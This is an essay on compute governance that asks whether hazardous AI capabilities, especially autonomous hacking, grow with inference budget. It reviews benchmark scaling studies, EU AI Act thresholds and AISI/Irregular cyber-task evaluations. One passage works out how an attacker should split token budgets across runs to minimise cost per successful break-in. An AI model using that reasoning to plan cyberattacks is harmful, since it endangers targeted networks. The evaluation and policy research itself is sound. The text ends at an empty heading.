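# Do hazardous AI capabilities grow with inference budget as benchmark scores do?

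## What is an inference budget, and what would a compute-per-task trigger do?

An AI language model uses computation at two stages. Its developer first trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, using a huge body of text and other data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Running the finished model on people's questions and jobs is called inference, and the operations this takes are inference compute, or test-time compute. An inference budget is a limit on how much inference a model may use in one attempt at a task. Whoever runs the model can state the limit in tokens (units of text), turns, money or time.

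According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, one request to a model takes far less compute than training it did, but all the requests to a popular model can together take several orders of magnitude more. More recently, using a lot of compute on a single task has become worthwhile. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, in which the score on a hard mathematics exam rises with the compute used per question.

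If performance in hacking or weapons-relevant biology improves with more inference compute, as it does in mathematics, a weaker model on a large budget could be as dangerous as a stronger model on a small one, and a regulator might want to count compute at the point of use. Under a per-task trigger, a provider's duties would begin once the inference compute spent on one task passed a set amount. If the threshold were, say, ten million tokens, asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph would never come near it, but an AI agent working overnight on a company's network might cross it. From then on, the provider would have to do whatever the rule required, perhaps log the job or check the customer's identity.

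### Three ways to spend more on a task

Evaluators usually set an inference budget as a cap on tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The caps vary widely. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by government testing bodies, agents had ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that allowed 50 million tokens for the same type of task and 100 million for an attack on a simulated network.

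The simplest way to use a larger budget is longer reasoning, in which the model writes more intermediate steps before answering. McFadyen and colleagues allowed models 16,000 tokens of reasoning per response.

Longer agent runs use extra budget differently. An agent is a model working in a loop with software tools: it issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command. A run is one attempt from start to stop. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that in hacking exercises, extra budget typically gives an agent longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover. A long run soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, so McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace the earlier part of its transcript with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

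Or one can simply try again. Longer reasoning and longer runs are both serial scaling, because the extra compute goes into one line of work, while several independent runs are parallel scaling. Evaluators report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If every run has the same chance p of success and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten would succeed at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time, but a model with no chance of success gains nothing from more runs. This calculation also assumes that someone can identify the successful run. That is easy for a hacker, because a break-in either works or fails, but checking a biological protocol could take weeks in a laboratory.

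The same issue arises within a single run, where evaluators may or may not tell the model whether its submitted answer is right. All the hacking results in McFadyen and colleagues come from runs with this correctness feedback.

### Why tokens only approximate compute

A token count is easy to read off a log, but it can mislead badly about the computation behind it.

Model size is one reason. Each token passes through the model's parameters, so a token from a larger model costs more. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) quotes 2024 prices of about 20 cents per million tokens for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and about 90 cents for the one with 70 billion. Both prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so the gap mostly reflects hardware costs. A cap fixed in tokens would therefore allow several times as much computation on the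 larger model.

Re-reading is the other reason, and it matters more for agents. In the simplest design, the model re-reads its whole transcript at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after a hundred turns, but the model has read about five million. *Proof of Time* (2026) found this pattern in practice: raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often raised token use by a larger factor. Most of that reading is cheap, though, because providers store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and charge much less for this cached input than for new output.

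*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's standard rates for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent used an average of 12.74 million input tokens per scenario, 12.59 million of them cached, and about 62,000 output tokens. The estimated cost was $17.13, compared with about $130 for the same tokens without caching.

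One remedy is to convert all tokens into a common unit. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses "output-equivalent tokens", which weight input by its price relative to output, so an input token to the small model GPT-5.4 Mini counts as 0.17 of an output token. With the same method and a separate weight for cached input, the 12.8 million raw tokens in the Astra example become about 340,000 output-equivalent tokens.

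Price is still a proxy for compute. In *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, output costs up to a hundred times as much as cached input. The paper calls a direct count of operations the ideal measure but uses price because the companies behind closed models rarely disclose the information needed for that count. A regulator with a per-task trigger would face the same obstacle unless the rule required companies to disclose it.

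### Which capabilities count as hazardous

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, named three dangers that policy has mostly focused on since: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control. Evaluators most often measure weapons-relevant biology, offensive hacking and autonomy, which roughly correspond to these dangers. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, which a system would need to escape control for any length of time.

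For hacking, evaluators use capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden string, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it must chain many steps together. McFadyen and colleagues cover 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one 32-step range. For biology, evaluators ask the model expert-written questions about pathogens and laboratory work, and sometimes run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. For autonomy, they time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an agent, and calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

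Some of these tests are closer to actual harm than others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) separates hands-on exercises, which bear on whether a model can mount expert-level attacks, from question sets, which measure knowledge. To retrieve a flag, a model must actually break into a practice target, while a model that correctly answers a question about a virus is still far from making a weapon.

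### The rule that already exists, and why it counts training compute

European law already ties duties to an amount of compute, but that amount is for training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives that threshold, and the Commission can change it as the technology develops. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach the threshold.

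The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute. For standard large language models, it is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. A model with 200 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about eight trillion tokens. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, but carries the burden of proof.

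Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a proxy for risk. It starts from scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Lower error tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. Compute is also easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Cheating is hard because a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model.

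Each of those relationships is only approximate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that training compute relates smoothly to error but much less smoothly to real-world abilities. Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute an imperfect proxy, good as an initial filter for picking out models to study more closely but poor as a guide to which safeguards a model needs. A per-task trigger should also be judged as an initial filter. It would not have to measure danger precisely, but it would have to work better than the alternatives.

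### What the training threshold misses

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because the scaling laws describe only that run. The EU counts more than this, but it also stops at deployment. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the law's reasoning, covers activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". If a developer runs a model to generate private training data, that inference therefore counts towards the threshold, including the samples the developer discards, but none of it counts if a customer uses the same compute to solve a hard problem with the finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act with the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

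A model trained with less compute than the EU line could still perform like one well above it. Under Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference has about the same effect as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU line, gets 10,000 times the usual inference, its effective training compute is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8. It should therefore perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU line.

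I would treat that figure as an illustration.

 

The rule comes from earlier studies of the general trade-off between training and inference. Ord adds a serious limit, which is that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau where extra compute stops helping. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the essay from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is also more cautious. Its abstract uses "potentially undermine" where the original used "derail" to describe the effect of inference scaling on governance by training thresholds.

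The EU Act does let the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating a biology model trained with 10^24 operations. But designation applies to a model regardless of how much compute any particular user runs it with. Ord argues that the present system regulates dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would have to regulate uses, which is harder.

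### The argument for a per-task trigger

Put as plainly as possible, the argument for a trigger goes like this:

1. Scores on ordinary benchmarks rise when a model gets a larger inference budget.
2. Hazardous capabilities rise with budget in the same way.
3. So some amount of compute per task marks the point at which a use becomes dangerous, and the law can attach duties to it.

Testing whether benchmark scores rise with inference budget requires changing only the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* describes the cleanest such test, which takes one model's completed runs and identifies those that would still have succeeded under a lower cap. The tests also have to cover a wide range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on turns, in which case it is weak evidence about the model.

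Evidence about mathematics or programming cannot settle whether hazardous capabilities grow with inference budget. Each hazardous area needs its own curve of performance against budget, from tests that bear some relation to real harm. The benchmark evidence matters only where such curves are missing, and there the analogy between benchmarks and hazards may well fail. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively and on tasks that take people a long time. Hacking fits both descriptions, but much of biology fits only the second, because solutions have to be checked in a laboratory.

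The last claim needs the most evidence, and it does not follow from the other two. If a score gains five points with every doubling of the budget, the curve gives no reason to set a threshold at ten million tokens rather than five million or forty million. A regulator would need evidence that dangerous uses tend to fall above the threshold and harmless ones below it, and the threshold would have to keep separating the two when the next model manages the same break-in with fewer tokens, or when a user splits one job into twenty. Ordinary work also already uses many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues put the typical budget for one standard programming benchmark at up to 16 million tokens per run.

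## How do ordinary benchmark scores change when a model gets more compute?

The o1 chart that Ord reproduces comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It plots accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying test for the US mathematical olympiad, against compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so equal steps multiply compute by the same factor, and accuracy rises fairly smoothly along it.

*How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay on reasoning models, reports that o1's score on a version of the AIME rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80% with 100 times as much compute. If the score rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase added about 30 points. The essay describes almost the same increase for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. It also notes that some combinations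 of model and benchmark level off below 80%, or improve at a different and often slower rate.

These benchmarks are all exams and puzzles with definite right answers, so they don't show whether extra compute would help as much with medical advice or with a software job that takes hours.

### A test on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2026. They gave six models the same tools, prompts and budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting both input and output.

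Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of these runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first right answer. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been submitted and had to decide whether to continue. A run could include up to 999 submissions, but a separate model ended it after three or more equivalent answers in a row. The five benchmarks have 398 tasks in total, which makes nearly 24,000 runs across all models.

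To turn these runs into a scaling curve, the researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. The curve at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the best score in run i, κᵢ is the token count at which the run first reached that score, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals one if that happened within the budget and zero otherwise. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, this is simply the share of runs that had succeeded by the time they had used t tokens. The curve can never fall, because a wrong answer later in the run does not cancel an earlier right one.

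McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much the score rose between the budget that evaluators usually allow and their own much larger one. Where the usual budget is a range, as for the two software benchmarks, they started from its upper end.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
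| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Carry out jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve real software engineering problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
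| HealthBench | Respond to medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The margins of error are about as large as the gains, so the averages are rough. The FrontierMath result is the weakest. The study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems, so the 11.7-point gain equals between one and two extra problems solved, and the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

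The last column converts the study's figures to points gained per tenfold increase in budget, dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget multiple. By this measure, scores on TerminalBench's command-line tasks were still improving at least as fast as scores on Humanity's Last Exam. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, compared with 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its budget grew by only about a third, while the exam's grew almost eightyfold. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench look nearly flat by either measure.

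### Why the institute's blog reports a much larger software gain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, has also summarised this research for a general audience. Its summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports an improvement of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, far more than the 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table above.

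Most of the difference comes from the starting point. One million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks, which is about 0.9 to 7.3 million on TerminalBench and about 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The blog's figure therefore includes the steep part of the curve, while the table starts after it.

Different units probably account for the rest. The blog does not specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase, but its figure for Humanity's Last Exam suggests a relative increase. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on that benchmark up to 5 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.9 points over the much longer range from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. A curve that never falls cannot gain 22 points over part of a range where it gains 12 in total, so the blog's percentages must be relative unless it averages a different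 set of runs.

On that reading, the two sources agree. The average TerminalBench score at 10 million tokens was about 66%, so a 25% relative gain implies a score of about 53% at 1 million. The score rose by roughly 13 points over the tenfold increase, and only 1.3 of those points came after 7.3 million tokens.

Software benchmark scores depend heavily on budget, but evaluators already tend to use budgets large enough to capture most of the gain. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed that gain.

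### Where the curves flatten

To see whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope at the end:

g = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The gain g is the number of points added by the last doubling of the budget, divided by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. It estimates how many points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if its score kept rising at the same rate. A curve counts as having reached a plateau if g is below one, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

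By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models that the institute tested on isolated hacking tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept climbing. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between the usual budget and the cap, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving. With feedback, Claude Opus 4 was also still improving at the cap.

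A single run can change whether a curve counts as flat or rising under this test. Each curve on a 100-task benchmark rests on 500 runs, so one extra success adds 0.2 points. If one run first succeeds in the second half of the budget, g is about 0.7 and the curve counts as flat, but if two do, g is about 1.3 and it counts as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one late success is enough for a curve to count as rising. This sensitivity probably explains the odd results on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Claude Opus 4.6 only with it.

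Some of the curves are also flat because the runs ended early. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of the unsuccessful runs stopped because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and very few ran out of tokens. HealthBench had the fewest, with at most one run in 200 using up its budget of 10 million tokens. Its flat curve therefore shows that models settled on an answer quickly under this set-up, and is poor evidence of what they would achieve with a method that kept them working. On TerminalBench, by contrast, more than a third of the unsuccessful runs did run out of tokens.

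### Why more attempts raise scores, and why the gains stop

Repeated attempts are the easiest kind of scaling to analyse. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With 45 attempts, it is about 90%. The model is no better at the task, but anyone who can run 45 attempts will probably solve it.

A benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Imagine one with 100 tasks: 30 that the model solves half the time, 40 that it solves 5% of the time, and 30 that it can never solve. The expected number of tasks solved at least once is

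30 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) + 40 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

for k attempts at each task. One attempt gives a score of 17, ten attempts give 46, and a hundred give 70. A thousand attempts also give 70. Drawn against a logarithmic budget axis, the score rises by 29 points and then by 24, which looks very much like a straight line, and then it stops.

The score rises as the model solves the harder tasks one after another, and levels off at the share of tasks it can solve at all. When measuring hazards, however, a plateau doesn't show that the remaining tasks are impossible. If some of the 30 "impossible" tasks had a success rate of one in 100,000, the curve would look just as flat at a thousand attempts and start rising again much later.

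The same arithmetic suggests that questions in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. If every question had the same small chance of success, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take about seven times as many attempts. The climb on the o1 chart took about 100 times the compute. The comparison is loose, since o1 spent the compute on thinking for longer rather than on repeated attempts, but a mixture of easy and hard questions would make the score rise more slowly in this way.

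Longer runs work differently because some tasks require a minimum number of tokens. An agent cannot repair a large program without reading much of it, for example. AISI compared the tokens agents needed with the time skilled people needed on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens used more on tasks that took people longer. The fitted exponent was between roughly 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. The variation around the trend was large, and AISI has so far tested it only in these two fields.

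If a benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in budget lets the model solve the same number of additional tasks. This also produces a log-linear curve, though for a different reason.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes dividing the cost of an AI run by the cost of having a person do the same job. If the model does better because it spends a larger fraction of the human cost, that is inference scaling. If the fraction stays the same while the model takes on bigger jobs, it is working at its usual efficiency. Token counts don't distinguish the two cases, so a trigger based on tokens would treat a model using many tokens on a short problem like one doing a long but routine job.

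### Someone has to recognise the right answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved even if nobody can tell which of the answers is right.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it entered a version of o1, trained further for programming, under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem, and the system wrote many more than that, so it had to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points by choosing with the help of test cases and a learned scoring function, whereas choosing at random would have given about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold. The system needed no selection method in that case because the official checker identified the correct programs.

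When there is no checker, one can sample many answers and take the most common. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per question and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64. Ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function gave 93%. Taking the most common answer works only if it is the right one, so it would be useless on a task the model gets right 5% of the time and usually gets wrong in the same way. It also helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert knowledge in physics, chemistry and biology, where using 64 answers raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. The score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

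Correctness feedback plays the same role within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Feedback had a smaller but still significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro, and made no significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and HealthBench. That makes sense for TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the model can check its work by running code.

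They also compared one long run (pass@1) with ten shorter ones (pass@10) at the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks that consist of questions without tools:

- HealthBench went from 0.50 to 0.78.
- Humanity's Last Exam went from 0.42 to 0.61.
- FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench gained between 3 and 6 points.

On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run using the same total budget. These problems take sustained work, and a tenth of the budget was often too little to finish one.

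HealthBench scores stay flat when a single run gets more tokens, but rise 28 points when the tokens are split across separate runs. This is probably partly because a fresh start gives the model another chance at a different answer, while a model that continues the same run tends to repeat itself. Two features of the scoring also make the gain look larger than it is.

HealthBench scores answers on a continuous scale, but pass@k needs a pass or a fail. McFadyen and colleagues therefore set the pass mark at 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. Using the median means about half of all runs pass, so the starting figure of 0.50 does not measure medical skill.

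The marking is also noisy. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, grades each answer against criteria written by doctors. Compared with the grades of two stronger models, its scores were more than 0.2 too high for 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. Errors in both directions cancel out in an average, as the researchers argue, but the best of ten attempts is a maximum, which favours answers that the grader happened to overrate. Some of the 28 points must come from this, though the study does not allow a precise estimate. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, because the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers there.

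Even with a perfect grader, a patient who receives ten pieces of medical advice and has no doctor to consult cannot tell which is best. The 0.78 figure applies to a user with an expert at hand. Other users gain from splitting the budget only as far as they can judge the answers themselves. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that using a language model as the judge can close much of the gap between users with and without an expert on some benchmarks.

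### Plateaus in public test results

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) collected published scores and token counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed international limits on training compute, so he had a direct interest in whether developers could use inference to get around such limits.

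He sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then did the same for models released in each half-year. The curves moved up over time, as one would expect from better models, but in every period the gains shrank as token use grew. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it may seem, because each band contains different models and the curve does not show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. A high-token band includes both mediocre models that are wordy and strong models that are thinking hard, so its average will be lower if it has few strong models. The benchmarks are mostly science and mathematics with checkable answers. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the data are sparse and that his analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which produced the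 largest gains on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench in the institute's study.

Comparing scores across models can hide a plateau or create the appearance of one. Ord points to a chart in which ARC-AGI scores keep rising over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the range runs from o1-mini at the bottom to o3 at the top, so part of the rise comes from o3 being a better model.

Ruiloba Portilla holds the model fixed in only one comparison, where the results are more mixed. It compares the low and high reasoning settings of OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models usually scored higher on the high setting, but the benefit varied greatly between benchmarks. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more.

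His analysis and the institute's both find that the budget up to which models keep improving has been growing, which matters for any fixed threshold. In his data, the token count at which scores peak generally rises from one half-year to the next, with the long-document test as the main exception. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models scored higher at large budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, and that on FrontierMath and TerminalBench they also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. The point at which last year's model plateaued can therefore be a poor guide to where this year's will level off.

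### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Extra compute can also lower scores. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. In one simple task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant probability statements, and has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

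Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In the transcripts, models pick up the irrelevant numbers, consider the simple answer, and then return to the irrelevant numbers. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further when the question contained five distractors, from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

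That last result needs some care, because Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up they asked the model to use a certain budget, and in the other they let it reason freely, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. R1's collapse appeared only in the free set-up, where a long answer may be long because the model was already confused. Results on logic puzzles also differed between the set-ups. Several models improved when asked to use a larger budget, but most did worse on the longer of their free answers. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is stronger, since its accuracy on the counting questions fell in both set-ups.

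The researchers designed these tasks to produce failures, and they found no such decline in accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The decline also did not affect every model. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, OpenAI's o3 did better with a larger reasoning budget, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%.

Training seems to matter as well. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports inverse scaling in models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer, and a conventionally trained model's accuracy fluctuated without clear benefit. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning itself, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%.

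The institute's main curves could not show any of this, because each run is scored by its best answer. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs that had no feedback, using only the first or the last submission, which is closer to how people use a model. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working fix kept it. The value of a larger budget therefore depends partly on whether the user can test every answer along the way, which gives the higher score, or has to trust the final one.

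## Does success on hacking exercises rise with more compute?

The benchmark results suggest that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. Hacking exercises allow this, because an agent can try an idea on the target, see what happens and try something else. Until late 2025, though, raising the compute limit on these exercises mostly left scores unchanged. Agents lost track of what they had done, planned badly over long stretches and failed to recover from mistakes.

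That changed with the models of November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026.

### What AISI and Irregular found

AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their own private hacking tasks, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both condensed the agent's earlier history to keep long runs going.

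Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow. In AISI's runs, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, although it took five times as many extra tokens.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. But the number of tasks is small, about six if this set was as large as the 71-task set in AISI's later work.

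Older models also improved with budget, but by less. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the software around it, including the tool that condensed the history. But all the models had the same type of software, which suggests that the difference between old and new ones comes from the models themselves. AISI also cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that a larger sample could shift the plateaus.

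A single attacker could afford any of these runs. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Evaluators pay more because they need many runs. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, at $10 per attempt, cost $3,550 for one model.

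### What a successful break-in costs

A success rate of 2% sounds reassuring until one knows the price of an attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes a second measure, the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. For a budget cap B, this is

cost per success = C(B) / P(B)

where C(B) is the average amount spent per run and P(B) is the share of runs that succeed.

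On one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Both success rates are very low, but a petty criminal could afford either price. The estimates are rough, since a 4.16% rate could come from a single success in 24 runs.

Changing the cap changes this cost in a predictable way. Take an invented example in which an agent attempts one task 100 times, and every failed run uses up its whole budget:

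| Cap per run | Successful runs | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $10 | 20 | $920 | $46 |
| $50 | 25 | $3,995 | $160 |

With a $2 cap, nearly every run stops before the agent makes progress. With a $10 cap, most of the runs that would ever succeed have time to do so. Raising the cap to $50 lets five more runs succeed, but the other 75 each spend another $40 after a fatal mistake or on a hopeless approach. Including the money spent on failed runs, the five extra successes cost an average of $615 each.

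AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in cost per success on their difficult tasks. A score can therefore still be climbing after extra spending has stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the success rate P(B) on a task rises by b points with every doubling of the cap B, and most runs fail after spending all of it. The cost per success is then proportional to B / P(B), which is lowest when P(B) = b / ln 2, or about 1.44 × b. If each doubling adds five points, that minimum is at the cap where about 7% of runs succeed. Beyond that cap, starting a new run is cheaper than continuing the current one. Single tasks need not follow this curve, because AISI's regular rise is an average over many tasks.

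An attacker who can retry freely should therefore use moderate budgets and many runs. Someone who gets only one chance, perhaps because the target would notice a failed attempt, should spend as much as possible on it. A badly chosen cap can waste a lot of money. In Irregular's second challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average run cost $40.18, so most of the money went to unsuccessful runs.

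### Newer models gain more from the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues extended the evidence to ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

A curve can count as still rising on little evidence. Each curve rests on 355 runs, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, so two runs that first succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens would be enough. For the weakest models, "still rising" may therefore mean very little.

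Comparing models by release date gives better evidence. Later models tended to have steeper curves, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and steepness, where 1 would mean that every later model had a steeper curve than every earlier one. Release date correlated equally strongly with success at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

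McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways in which a newer model can be better. For a task of average difficulty, their regressions estimate these differences between the oldest and newest models, released a year apart:

- The newest model was about 49 points more likely to solve the task in at least two of its five attempts.
- On tasks a model could solve at all, the newest succeeded about 22 points more often.
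- On those same tasks, the newest needed about a quarter as many output tokens.

The last figure comes from a coefficient of −0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and 10^−0.6 is about 0.25. It counts only the tokens the model writes, not the much larger number it re-reads. Even so, a break-in that took a large budget in spring 2025 could take a much smaller one a year later, and models can now complete harder tasks with the larger budget. The improvement is uneven, as AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

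### How the budget changes the apparent pace of progress

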